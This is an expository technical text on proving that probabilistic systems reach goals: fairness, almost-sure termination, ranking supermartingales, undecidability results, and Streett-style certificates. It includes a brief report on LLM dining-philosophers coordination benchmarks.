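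A random run is almost surely extremely fair. An outcome with a fixed positive probability almost surely occurs infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances, so the runs that violate extreme fairness for any one condition and outcome have probability zero. Only countably many formulas can express these conditions, so all the violating runs together also have probability zero. Any property that holds on all extremely fair runs therefore holds almost surely.

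The converse fails. Suppose a coin's state records only the latest toss, and the run repeats heads, heads, tails, tails forever. Both heads and tails come next infinitely often from each state, so the run is extremely fair. It never contains three heads in a row, although a random run almost surely does.

If each state instead records how many heads have just occurred in a row, the repeating run is no longer fair, because it visits the state "two heads" infinitely often but never gets a third. Adding an automaton's memory to the model, as planners do for temporal formulas, has the same effect. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that on finite systems, strong fairness applied to each transition is as powerful as any fairness assumption for proving that a run reaches a goal. Under this assumption, a run that visits a state infinitely often also visits each of that state's successors infinitely often,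 so it can't avoid a goal that stays reachable.

Software can also check probability-one claims directly. Pnueli and Zuck (1993), in *Probabilistic verification*, give a procedure for checking finite-state programs against claims written in a restricted temporal logic.

### Two meanings of "almost every run"

Choosing a fairness assumption can seem arbitrary, since almost anything can be proved under a strong enough one. Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system *fairly correct* if it meets its specification under at least one fairness assumption. They show that a system is fairly correct exactly when the runs that meet the specification form a *co-meager* set, topology's version of "almost all".

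This definition can be understood through a game in which two players take turns extending a finite run, each adding as many steps as they like. The second player wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification, and otherwise the first player wins. The set of runs that satisfy the specification is co-meager if the second player has a winning strategy. For "eventually heads", the second player can win by adding one toss of heads.

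For omega-regular properties of finite Markov chains, a set of runs is co-meager exactly when it has probability one. Once the chain is combined with an automaton for the property, a random run almost surely enters a region that no run can leave and in which every state can reach every other. It then visits all the region's states infinitely often. Either player in the game can also force this. If all the reachable regions satisfy the property, the second player wins and the probability is one. If one of them violates it, the first player can go there on the first move, and a random run also reaches it with positive probability.

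Outside this class, the two notions can differ completely. The proportion of heads in fair coin tosses tends to 1/2 with probability one. But in the game, the first player can add enough tails at every turn to push the proportion below 1/4, so the set of runs where it tends to 1/2 is not co-meager. A fairness assumption can ensure that heads keeps occurring, but not that it occurs half the time, so it can't replace probabilities in a requirement on a long-run average.

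They can also disagree about a simple "eventually" claim if there are infinitely many states. The agent with hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on can fail at any time, so the second player can always force a failure. The set of failing runs is therefore co-meager, but its probability is 1/2.

### When the chance fades

The finite-state argument doesn't apply to that agent because its chance of failing within the next k steps shrinks toward zero, whatever k is, so no single c works for all its states. The scheduler's abilities can also matter more when there are infinitely many states. In *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties*, Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen studied processes that communicate over unreliable channels with no limit on the number of waiting messages. In these systems, unlike in finite MDPs, whether a property holds with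 probability one can depend on the type of scheduler allowed.

A learning agent can lose its guarantee in the same way, even in a small environment, if it explores less over time. Suppose that at step t the agent tries a random action with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise takes the action that looks best. It will almost surely explore infinitely often, because these probabilities have an infinite sum. But the probability that it ever explores twice in a row is at most

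1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + 1/(4·5) + … = 1/2.

If reaching the goal takes two exploratory actions in a row, the agent misses it with probability at least 1/2, even though the goal is always reachable. A fully greedy agent never explores, so it may have no path to the goal. If training instead leaves an alternative action with a tiny but fixed probability, the almost-sure guarantee still holds in a finite environment, but the agent may take impractically long to reach the goal.

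Copies of a language model can face the philosophers' original problem if they nearly always make the same choice. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a model choose their actions simultaneously. An episode counted as a deadlock if at any step the philosophers held all the forks but none had two, or if they had not eaten enough after 30 steps. Deadlock rates ranged from 25 percent for GPT-5.2 to 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 percent for random play. With only 20 to 30 episodes per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance.

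When prompted to vary its timing at random, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes. A fixed rule, with even-numbered philosophers reaching right first and odd-numbered ones reaching left first, also prevented deadlock and produced 0.73 meals per step instead of 0.28. Designers who can give agents different roles may not need randomness to break the tie.

This test is stricter than Lehmann and Rabin's guarantee, which allows all the philosophers to hold one chopstick each for a moment, as long as they put them down and somebody eventually eats.

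A later experiment showed that agents can avoid deadlock without ever eating. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), each of five philosophers got one turn per round, in random order, for five rounds. The schedule was therefore fair, and three turns were enough to pick up two forks and eat. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 17 percent, but its philosophers never ate in 30 episodes. Its average reward was still 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, because an episode without deadlock earned a full point even if nobody ate.

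## How is reaching a goal with probability one proved?

The standard example of a liveness proof is a proof of termination, which shows that a program eventually stops. Any "eventually" requirement becomes a termination requirement if the system stops once it reaches its goal. For a program without randomness, the usual proof uses a *ranking function*, which assigns each state a natural number that decreases at every step. A natural number can't decrease forever, so the program stops, and the starting value is an upper bound on the number of steps.

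This method can fail when a program makes random choices. *Probabilistic Termination* (Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns, 2015) gives the example of a loop that runs until a counter reaches 0, where each step lowers the counter by 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing. The loop stops almost surely, but it has no ranking function, because a step that does nothing leaves the state and its rank unchanged. However, the counter's expected value falls by 1/2 per step, and proofs of almost-sure termination build on quantities like this.

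In a finite model, it is enough to check which transitions are possible. Programs with unlimited counters or queues have infinitely many states and need other proofs.

### Three notions of termination

A program's steps may depend on a policy as well as on chance. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, compare three requirements on such programs:

- *Almost-sure termination*: under every policy, the program stops with probability one.
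- *Positive almost-sure termination*: under every policy, the expected number of steps is finite.
- *Bounded termination*: a single number limits the expected number of steps under all policies.

Bounded termination implies positive termination, which implies almost-sure termination. If the program leaves no choices to a policy, bounded and positive termination are the same.

A quiz described by Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns shows the difference between them. A contestant guesses the answer to each question and is right half the time. After n right answers, the contestant may stop and take 3^n dollars. A wrong answer after n right ones ends the quiz with a consolation prize of n dollars. The program then pays out either amount at one dollar per step.

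If the contestant plans to stop after 10 right answers, the program runs for about 61 steps on average. With a plan to stop after 20, it runs for about 3,300 steps, and with a plan never to stop, only 3. Every plan has a finite expected running time, but no single bound holds for all plans, so termination is positive but not bounded.

The policies in these definitions are deterministic. If a contestant first drew n at random, with probability proportional to 1/n², the expected time would be infinite.

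### A quantity that falls on average

A *ranking supermartingale* is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to each state. The expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed ε > 0 at the next step from every state except the goal, whatever the policy does.

Let T be the number of steps until the program reaches the goal, and let Vₙ be the value of V after n steps. The program is still running after n steps with probability P(T > n), and only then does V have to fall. Therefore

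E[Vₙ₊₁] ≤ E[Vₙ] − ε P(T > n).

Adding these inequalities for the first n steps gives

E[Vₙ] ≤ V(start) − ε (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)).

The left side can't be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most V(start)/ε, however large n is. As n grows, this sum tends to the expected value of T. Hence

E[T] ≤ V(start)/ε.

Since the sum stays finite, its terms must tend to zero, so the program reaches the goal with probability one.

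For example, suppose an agent has a backlog of 10 tasks. At each step it finishes a task with probability 2/3 and otherwise receives a new one. The backlog is a random walk on the nonnegative integers that stops at 0. With V(x) = x, the average change in V per step is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent clears the backlog in at most 10/(1/3) = 30 steps on average, and in this case the bound is exact.

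Conversely, if termination is bounded, there is always a ranking supermartingale. One example is the function V that gives the highest expected number of remaining steps any policy can achieve from each state. Each step uses up one of them, so V falls by at least 1 on average. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) describes the expected time as the least solution of an equation. Without a policy, the equation is "time from here = 1 + average time from the next state". Ranking supermartingales with ε = 1 are the finite functions that satisfy this equation with "at least" in place of "equals", and none of them can be below the expected time.

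### Same graph, different probabilities

Changing only the probability that the agent finishes a task can change all the answers. The table gives the results for a backlog of 10.

| Chance of finishing a task | Average change per step | Chance of ever clearing the backlog | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.501 | −0.002 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
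| 0.499 | +0.002 | 0.96 | infinite |
| 1/3 | +1/3 | 0.001 | infinite |

Suppose the symmetric walk in the third row also stops if it reaches some high level N. Its position x doesn't change on average, so its expected final position is still 10. The walk must end at 0 or N, so it ends at N with probability 10/N and at 0 with probability 1 − 10/N. As N grows, the probability of reaching 0 tends to 1.

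The quantity x(N − x) falls by exactly 1 per step on average, so a walk starting at 10 takes an expected 10(N − 10) steps to reach 0 or N. Reaching 0 takes at least as long as reaching either endpoint, and this bound grows without limit as N increases, so the expected time to reach 0 is infinite. The symmetric walk therefore terminates almost surely but does not satisfy positive almost-sure termination, which requires a finite expected time.

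In the last row, (1/2)^x stays the same on average. It equals 1 when x = 0 and tends to zero as x grows, so the probability of ever clearing a backlog of x tasks is (1/2)^x. For 10 tasks, this is about one in a thousand.

All five walks have the same possible transitions, so in an infinite state space, whether a program terminates almost surely can depend on the exact probabilities. An error of 0.002 in one of them can change the answer. If the agent turned away new tasks whenever it had 100, the state space would be finite and the backlog would almost surely reach 0 in every row. But in the last row this would take about 7.6 × 10^30 steps on average.

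### Finding the function

*Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) brought ranking supermartingales into program analysis, building on a theorem Foster published in 1953 for Markov chains. In one of the paper's examples, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per round. In each round, the hare jumps with probability 1/2, by a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. On average, the hare moves 2.5 units per round, so the tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5.

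When the hare overtakes the tortoise, it is at most 9 units ahead, so the tortoise's lead plus 9 is never negative. This quantity starts at 39 and falls by 1.5 per round on average, so the expected length of the race is at most 39/1.5 = 26 rounds.

The software looks for a suitable weighted sum of the program's variables. It uses Farkas' lemma to turn the conditions on the weights into linear inequalities. The lemma also gives certificates for finite models. On a laptop, the search for functions that, on average, stay the same or never rise took less than 0.1 seconds for each of 11 small programs. The method does not allow a policy to make choices. It also can't handle the symmetric walk, whose expected time to reach the goal is infinite, because a ranking supermartingale exists only when that time is finite.

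Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns extended the method to programs with policies. They also refuted the claim, undisputed for a decade, that the method works for every positively terminating program. It fails on the quiz because V(start)/ε would have to be at least the expected time of every plan, and these times have no upper limit.

They also considered a prize of 2^n dollars, for which the expected times do have a common limit. They argued that no ranking function exists in this case either, but their calculation left out the time that the questions take. If each question takes one step, the function 2^m + m + 3 works, where m is the number of right answers so far. A question leads to m + 1 right answers or to a payout of m dollars, so the average value after it is

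½(2^(m+1) + m + 4) + ½m = 2^m + m + 2,

which is exactly 1 less than before. Their formal theorem concerns a stricter notion, in which one random process must rank all policies at once. This amounts to letting the contestant foresee the first mistake and stop just before it, which makes the expected prize infinite.

### Several functions in order

A single simple function is often hard to find for a program with nested loops. Suppose an agent has x jobs left, and starting a job splits it into x² subtasks. Each attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability 1/2. No weighted sum of jobs and remaining subtasks falls at every step, because starting a job can add arbitrarily many subtasks.

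*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) uses an ordered list of functions instead. At every step, one function in the list must fall by at least ε on average, and those before it must not rise on average. Those after it may rise by any amount. In the example, the list is (jobs, subtasks). Attempting a subtask lowers the second function by 1/2 on average and leaves the first unchanged, and starting a job lowers the first by 1. Agrawal and colleagues proved that such a list guarantees almost-sure termination under every policy. They also proved that, for programs with linear arithmetic, software can find lists of linear functions in polynomial time.

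Requiring the functions to be nonnegative is restrictive, but dropping the requirement can make a proof invalid. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and at step t it falls by 2^(t+2) with probability 1/2^(t+1) and otherwise rises by 1. On average, the falls subtract 2 per step and the rises add less than 1, so the quantity drops by more than 1 per step. But with probability 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 0.58, no fall ever happens and the quantity rises forever.

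*On Lexicographic Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2021) safely relaxes the requirement. A function in the list must be nonnegative only when it or a later function is the one that falls, and a further condition on expected values excludes cases like the one above. Combining proofs for separate loops also requires care. Chatterjee, Goharshady and their co-authors (2019) showed that a modular rule proposed by Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns can accept programs that do not terminate almost surely.

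### When the average does not fall

An older rule by McIver and Morgan uses an integer that stays between two fixed limits and falls with at least some fixed probability at every step. Its average doesn't have to fall. The rule doesn't cover the symmetric walk, because a program that meets these conditions can stop within the same fixed number of steps from any state. The walk needs at least x steps to reach 0 from x, and x can be arbitrarily large.

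McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, removed the upper limit. Their rule requires a nonnegative function V that is 0 only at the goal and never rises on average. Whenever its value is v, the next step must also lower it by at least d(v) with probability at least p(v). Both d and p must be positive and must not increase with v, but they may tend to zero as v grows.

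This is enough because, while V stays below a chosen high level H, each step lowers it by at least d(H) with probability at least p(H). Unless V reaches H first, there will almost surely be a series of such steps long enough to bring it to 0. Since V never rises on average, it reaches H with probability at most V(start)/H. This tends to zero as H grows, so the program terminates almost surely.

For the symmetric walk, V(x) = x satisfies the rule, with d = 1 and p = 1/2. The walk on a two-dimensional grid, where each step goes in one of four directions with equal probability, is much harder to handle. Pólya proved in 1921 that it also reaches any given point almost surely. In three dimensions, a walk that starts next to its goal reaches it with probability only about 0.34. McIver and colleagues knew from classical theory that a suitable function exists for the two-dimensional walk, but could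 not write one down.

### A rule for every terminating program

None of these papers proved that its rule covers every program that terminates almost surely. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, gave the first rule that provably does, and so settled a question that had been open for 40 years. It applies to programs with finitely many options at each random or policy choice. The rule separates two tasks that earlier rules gave to one function:

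- V is a nonnegative supermartingale. It never rises on average, and it measures how unlikely the program is to reach a state.
- U is a natural number that measures the distance to the goal and is 0 at the goal.

For every number r, U must be bounded above on the states where V is at most r. From each of these states, a random step must lower U with probability at least some ε_r > 0, and any other step must always lower it.

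The proof that the rule is valid divides runs into two kinds. On runs where V stays below some r, U stays below some limit H, so the program always has a chance of at least (ε_r)^H of reaching the goal within H steps. These runs therefore almost surely reach it. The remaining runs, on which V exceeds every r, have total probability zero because V reaches any given r with probability at most V(start)/r.

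The harder part is completeness, which means that every almost-surely terminating program has a suitable V and U. For U, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana take the length of the shortest path to the goal, maximized over policies. To construct V, they number the reachable states 0, 1, 2, …, with the goal as state 0. Let R(i, n) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a state numbered n or higher from state i. The construction has three steps:

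1. For each i, R(i, n) tends to 0 as n grows. Given any δ > 0, there is a number k such that the program stops within k steps with probability above 1 − δ under every policy. It can reach only finitely many states in k steps. If n is above all their numbers, only runs longer than k steps can get that far, so R(i, n) is at most δ.
2. For a fixed n, R(i, n) never rises on average as the program moves from state to state, because a step can't improve the best chance of reaching the distant states on average. But R(i, n) is never above 1, so it doesn't limit U.
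3. They therefore add up many such functions. They choose n₁, n₂, … so that R(i, nⱼ) is at most 2^(−j) for every i up to j, and set V(i) = R(i, n₁) + R(i, n₂) + …. This sum is finite for every state. A state numbered nₘ or higher has a value of at least m, since its first m terms are all 1. Only finitely many states then have a value of at most r, so U has a maximum among them.

For the symmetric walk, R(x, n) is x/n for x up to n, and the chosen numbers are nⱼ = j × 2^j (2, 8, 24, 64, ...). The resulting V grows slowly, reaching about 5.1 at x = 100. The simpler choice V(x) = U(x) = x also works.

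The construction uses probabilities that we are unlikely to know before proving termination, so it shows that a certificate exists but gives no practical way to find one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) identifies finding the certificate as the central practical problem of the approach.

### Testing the new rule

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also gave an explicit proof for the two-dimensional walk. Their distance U is |x| + |y|, which falls with probability at least 1/4, and their V is √ln(1 + r), where r is the straight-line distance from the goal at (0, 0). Far from the goal, V never rises on average, but it can near the goal, contrary to what they state. At (1, 1), for example, V is about 0.939, while its average over the four neighboring points is about 0.958.

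A classical function called the potential kernel fixes the proof. Its value at a point is a sum over all n, where the nth term is the probability that a walk started at the goal is back there after n steps, minus the probability that it is then at the point. The function's expected value after one step equals its current value everywhere except at the goal, and the function grows without limit with distance from the goal, so it and the same U together meet the rule's conditions.

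Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana used the completeness proof to show that the 2018 rule is complete too. Researchers, including those who proposed the rule, had believed that it could not prove termination for some almost-surely terminating programs. The proof takes the logarithm of the V constructed above, which makes it fall slightly on average at certain states. This leaves room to adjust the values until no two states share one, and the adjusted function satisfies the 2018 rule.

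The certificates can still be much less natural. In one example program, x starts at 2 and the program tosses a coin until it lands tails. Each heads replaces x with 2^x, and after tails the program counts x down to 0. With the newer rule, U is essentially x, and V rises by 1 with each heads, falls by 1 with tails and stays constant during the countdown.

The 2018 rule requires one function that falls throughout the countdown. This function can't rise on average, so each heads can at most double it, while x goes from 2 to 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. After three heads, the function is at most eight times its starting value but must fall 65,536 times, so each fall must be tiny.

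### What no method can decide

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program terminates, even without randomness, but if a program does halt, running it will eventually confirm this. Kaminski and Katoen (2015) showed in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* that almost-sure termination is harder than ordinary termination. A program terminates almost surely if, for every δ > 0, there is a number n such that it stops within n steps with probability at least 1 − δ. A finite calculation can confirm this condition for any single δ, but almost-sure termination requires it to hold for infinitely many values of δ.

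Logicians rank undecidable problems by the pattern of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" in their definitions. Σ⁰ₙ contains the problems definable with n alternating blocks of quantifiers over numbers, starting with "there is", and Π⁰ₙ contains those definable with n blocks starting with "for every". The halting problem is in Σ⁰₁. The table gives the exact levels for a program with a fixed input.

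| Requirement | Without policy choices | With policy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure termination | Π⁰₂ | Π⁰₂ |
| Positive termination | Σ⁰₂ | Π¹₁ |
| Bounded termination | Σ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₂ |

Bounded termination means that there is a single limit c such that, for every policy and every n, the expected number of steps taken among the first n is at most c. For positive termination, c may depend on the policy. The definition then begins with "for every policy", and because a policy is an infinite object, this puts the problem in Π¹₁, a class beyond every level of the Σ⁰ and Π⁰ hierarchy.

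Requiring a program to terminate on all inputs adds another "for every" to the definition. For ordinary programs, this makes the halting problem harder, moving it from Σ⁰₁ to Π⁰₂. Almost-sure termination stays at Π⁰₂ because its definition already begins with "for every". Positive termination without policy choices rises from Σ⁰₂ to Π⁰₃.

These levels imply that, for each of the three requirements, no procedure can eventually confirm every program that meets it or eventually detect every program that violates it.

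The complete rule doesn't contradict this result. Completeness means only that a suitable V and U always exist, that formulas of arithmetic can define them, and that the resulting conditions are true. A computer can't always check those conditions, because they are statements of arithmetic and no algorithm can recognize all the true ones. If it could, trying every V and U in turn would eventually confirm every almost-surely terminating program.

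For positive termination under all policies, even this is impossible, because arithmetic can't express the requirement. Proofs need ordinals, which extend the natural numbers beyond infinity but still have no infinite decreasing sequence. In the quiz with a prize of 3^n dollars, no finite rank is high enough for the start, but the first infinite ordinal, ω, is. In 2023, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana showed that more complicated programs need ever larger ordinals, including every one that an algorithm can describe. They also gave a complete rule that combines ordinal ranks with ranking supermartingales. The rule is valid only for programs in which each random choice ends the program with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues it, but an algorithm can translate any program into this form.

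### Automatic disproofs and other recent work

A failed search for a certificate does not show that a program may run forever. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (Kassing, Nagel and colleagues, February 2026) gave the first automatic disproofs for term rewriting, a model of computation in which rules replace parts of an expression. Earlier tools such as Amber could do this only for programs written as sequences of commands.

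One of their examples has a single rule, which replaces g(x) by x with probability 2/3 and by g(g(x)) with probability 1/3. The number of g's follows the same walk as the backlog of tasks in the first row of the table, so the expected time until none are left is finite. A tool for ordinary programs would still report an endless loop, because g(x) can become g(g(x)), which contains g(x) again.

A disproof therefore requires counting the copies of the looping expression that each random outcome leaves. If the number stays the same on average, the computation contains a symmetric walk or an endless loop, so its expected time is not finite. If the number grows on average, the computation can run forever with positive probability. When x and g(g(x)) each have probability 1/2, the example terminates with probability one, but its expected time is infinite. When x has probability 1/3 and g(g(x))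 has probability 2/3, it can run forever with positive probability. Kassing and colleagues built the method into AProVE, a termination tool that counts the copies using dynamic programming.

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's completeness proof does not cover programs that draw values, such as the length of the hare's jump, from continuous distributions. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) gives sound and complete rules for almost-sure reachability in general Markov processes, which also combine a supermartingale with a distance. It also bounds the expected time to reach the goal and splits certificates by procedure, so that engineers don't need one function for the whole system. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a type system instead. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) includes Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's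 rule in certificates for requirements that go beyond reaching a goal once.

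## How are probability bounds and mixed specifications certified?

A ranking supermartingale proves that a process reaches its goal with probability one. Other requirements set a bound below one, such as a success probability of at least 0.999, or mix safety with liveness, as in "answer every request and never crash". Certificates for these requirements are also functions on the states, and their conditions can be checked one step at a time.

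### Bounding the probability of failure

The basic tool is *Ville's inequality*. If a nonnegative quantity starts at m and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most m/c. We can prove this by freezing the quantity once it reaches c or more. The frozen quantity never rises on average either, so its expected value after n steps is at most m. If it has reached c by then with probability q, its expected value is at least cq. So q is at most m/c, however large n is.

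Now let V assign a nonnegative number to each state, and suppose that

- V is at least 1 on every bad state;
- from every other state, the expected next value of V is at most its present value;
- V is at most p at the start.

Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most p. If we stop each run at its first bad state, V never rises on average and reaches 1 if the run fails, so Ville's inequality with c = 1 gives the bound. If an adversary picks the actions, the second condition must hold for every action.

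In the running example, let V be 0.1 for *working*, 1 for *crashed* and 0 for *finished*. From *working*, the expected next value of V is 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.1, so the agent stays safe forever with probability at least 0.9. Calculations over n steps only approach this bound.

The method also works with infinitely many states. Take the agent whose backlog rises by one task with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3, and suppose that it fails if the backlog reaches N. The function V(x) = 2^(x − N) equals 1 at N, and its expected next value is

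1/3 × 2^(x + 1 − N) + 2/3 × 2^(x − 1 − N) = (2/3 + 1/3) × 2^(x − N) = V(x).

An agent that starts with one task therefore reaches a backlog of 11 with probability at most 2^(−10), just under 0.1 percent. If the agent stops for good once its backlog is empty, the true probability is 1/2047, about half the bound. The function (2^x − 1)/(2^N − 1) certifies this exact value.

In general, the true probability of failure from each state is a valid V, and no valid V is lower. Every true upper bound on the probability of failure therefore has a certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result for chains with any kind of state space.

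If an idle agent can receive new tasks, V is no longer a certificate. Suppose a new task arrives with probability 1/3 per step when the backlog is empty. From 0, V rises on average by a third of 2^(−11), or about 0.00016. No other function can give a useful bound on the probability of ever failing, because this agent almost surely reaches a backlog of 11 eventually. But if V rises by at most r per step on average, the same argument bounds the probability of failure within n steps by V(start) + rn. For 100 steps, this bound is 1.7 percent.

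### Proving that success is likely

One can prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal by combining a safety proof with a termination proof. The safety proof uses a *stochastic invariant*, introduced by Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić in 2017, which is a region of states that a run leaves with probability at most p. Suppose one also proves that, with probability 1, the process either reaches its goal or leaves the region. Since it leaves with probability at most p, it reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − p.

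For example, suppose that the agent with one task becomes overloaded at a backlog of 11, and nobody knows what it does after that. It leaves the region from 0 to 10 with probability at most 2^(−10). The termination proof only has to hold inside this region. There, the backlog falls by 1/3 per step on average, so the agent almost surely clears it or leaves the region. The agent therefore clears the backlog with probability at least 99.9 percent, whatever it does when overloaded.

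### One form for all omega-regular properties

A *Streett pair* consists of two sets of states, A and B. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For example, strong fairness requires that a step that is available infinitely often (A) also happens infinitely often (B). A *Streett condition* is a finite list of such pairs, and a run must satisfy all of them.

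Any omega-regular property becomes a Streett condition once one combines the system with a suitable deterministic automaton, whose state records what matters about the past. These examples each need only one pair:

| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Never crash | a crash has occurred | no states |
| Eventually finish | the agent has not finished yet | no states |
| Recharge infinitely often | all states | recharging |
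| Answer every request | a request is waiting | no request is waiting |

In the first row, the automaton records a crash permanently, so a run that crashes once stays in A forever, and "only finitely often" means "never".

A *Streett supermartingale* certifies that a process satisfies a pair with probability one. It is a nonnegative function W on a region I, where the process starts in I and almost surely never leaves it. Within I,

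- from states in A but not in B, W falls on average by at least a fixed ε > 0;
- from states in neither set, W does not rise on average;
- from states in B, W may rise.

Between visits to B, W works like a ranking supermartingale that counts only visits to A. From a state where W = w, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most w/ε. So a run almost surely visits A only finitely often after its last visit to B.

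### What each kind of certificate can prove

The original definition, from 2024, also set a fixed limit M on the average rise of W from states in B. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, published in December 2025, showed that dropping this limit makes the certificates strictly more powerful. It compares them with two further kinds:

| Certificate | What it assigns to a state | What it can't prove |
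|---|---|---|
| Original Streett supermartingale | a number, with a limited rise from B | a program whose rounds keep getting longer |
| Generalized | a number, with any rise from B | cases where the expected number of visits to A before B is infinite |
| Lexicographic | an ordered list of numbers | that a symmetric walk returns to 0 infinitely often |
| Distribution-valued | a probability distribution | nothing that holds with probability one from every state |

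To see why the limit matters, suppose that a program takes n working steps in round n. Let A be the working steps and B the start of a round. The number of steps left in the round falls by 1 at each working step, so it is a generalized certificate. But it jumps by n at the start of round n, so its jumps eventually exceed any fixed M. No other generalized certificate keeps its jumps within a fixed limit either.

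A generalized certificate exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every state. Suppose that a process at 0 jumps to 2 with probability 1/2, to 4 with probability 1/4, to 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and then counts down by 1 per step. Let A be the numbers from 2 upward and B the number 1. The countdown always ends, but its expected length from 0 is infinite because each possible jump adds at least 1/2 to it, so no generalized certificate exists. A list of two functions works instead, with values (1, 0) at 0 and (0, x − 1) at any other x. The first entry falls when the process jumps, so the second may rise by any amount.

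Distribution-valued certificates put an upper bound on the whole distribution of the number of visits, not just the average. One exists whenever a process satisfies the pair with probability one from every state, but nobody has an algorithm to find them. Lexicographic certificates are easier to find. In tests on nine small programs, Kura and Unno's software found a lexicographic certificate for every program, taking at most 19 seconds each. It found generalized certificates for eight of the programs and original Streett supermartingales for five. Kura and Unno supplied the regions I by hand.

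### Splitting the proof into safety and termination

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues obtained complete certificates in May 2026 using only functions with ordinary numbers as values. The decomposition theorems split a property into a safety part and a liveness part. This method instead splits the proof. It uses one region I and, for each Streett pair (A, B), an *absorbing region* J that lies inside I and outside A. Three facts need proof:

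1. From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most β, for some fixed β < 1.
2. From every state in I, the process almost surely goes on to reach B, J or a state outside I.
3. The process leaves I with probability at most p.

If the first two hold for every pair, the process satisfies the whole Streett condition with probability at least 1 − p.

By the second fact, runs that stay in I and visit B only finitely often almost surely visit J infinitely often. After each visit to J, the process returns to A with probability at most β, so it makes k such returns with probability at most β^k. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so these runs almost surely visit A only finitely often. A run may leave an absorbing region, despite the region's name, as long as the probability of never visiting A again is at least 1 − β after each visit to the region.

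The basic safety certificate proves the first and third facts. Any rule for almost-sure termination, including Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's complete rule, can prove the second.

### The lending casino

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. While the gambler is in debt, the casino uses a biased coin, which the gambler wins with probability (1 − ε)/2. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually stay in debt forever. This is a Streett pair in which A is "solvent" (a wealth of 0 or more) and B is empty.

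Let I contain every state and J be "in debt". The third fact is then trivial, with p = 0. The first holds because a gambler who owes k dollars becomes solvent again with probability ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^k, which is highest for k = 1. With ε = 0.1, a gambler who owes $1 recovers with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The second holds because a solvent gambler's wealth follows a symmetric walk, which almost surely reaches −1. The function max(x + 1, 0), where x is the gambler's wealth, proves this under both the older rule by McIver and colleagues and the newer complete rule.

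So the gambler almost surely ends up in debt for good. At ε = 0.1, the chance of recovering at least 23 times is about 1 percent. But each solvent period has an infinite expected length, so no Streett supermartingale can prove the result, even without a limit on the rise from B.

### In what sense the method is complete

If a process meets its requirement with probability one, suitable regions I and J always exist. One can take I to be all states from which the requirement holds with probability one, and J to be the states in I but outside A from which the process returns to A with probability at most 1/2.

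If the probability is some p below one, the method can prove any bound below p, but not always p itself. Suppose the agent with hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on now finishes its task whenever it would have failed. It then eventually finishes with probability 1/2. The run that never finishes also has probability 1/2, and it passes through every unfinished state. The set I must exclude this run, so I must leave out some unfinished state, and the proof does not count runs that finish after that state. If I covers the first 49 steps, the method proves a bound of 0.49. Covering more steps brings the bound closer to 0.5, but the bound never reaches it.

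To show that the gap can always be this small, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues track the probability of success from the current state. By Lévy's zero-one law, this probability almost surely tends to 1 on runs that succeed and to 0 on runs that fail. It therefore almost surely stays above some positive floor on a successful run, and a run on which it stays above a fixed positive floor almost surely succeeds. They define I as the set of states where the probability is above a given floor. As the floor gets lower, the probability of staying in I approaches the probability of success.

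The regions exist in chains with any state space, but the complete certificates cover only chains with countably many states, because the termination rules they use are complete only for such chains. Nobody knows whether the result extends to MDPs. The proof defines the regions using the probabilities that an engineer wants to bound, so it doesn't show how to find the regions. Automating the search remains an open problem.

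### Templates and neural networks

One way to find a certificate is to fix its form in advance, for example as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A solver then looks for suitable values, as in the search for weighted sums that prove termination. The search fails if the program's only certificates have a different form.

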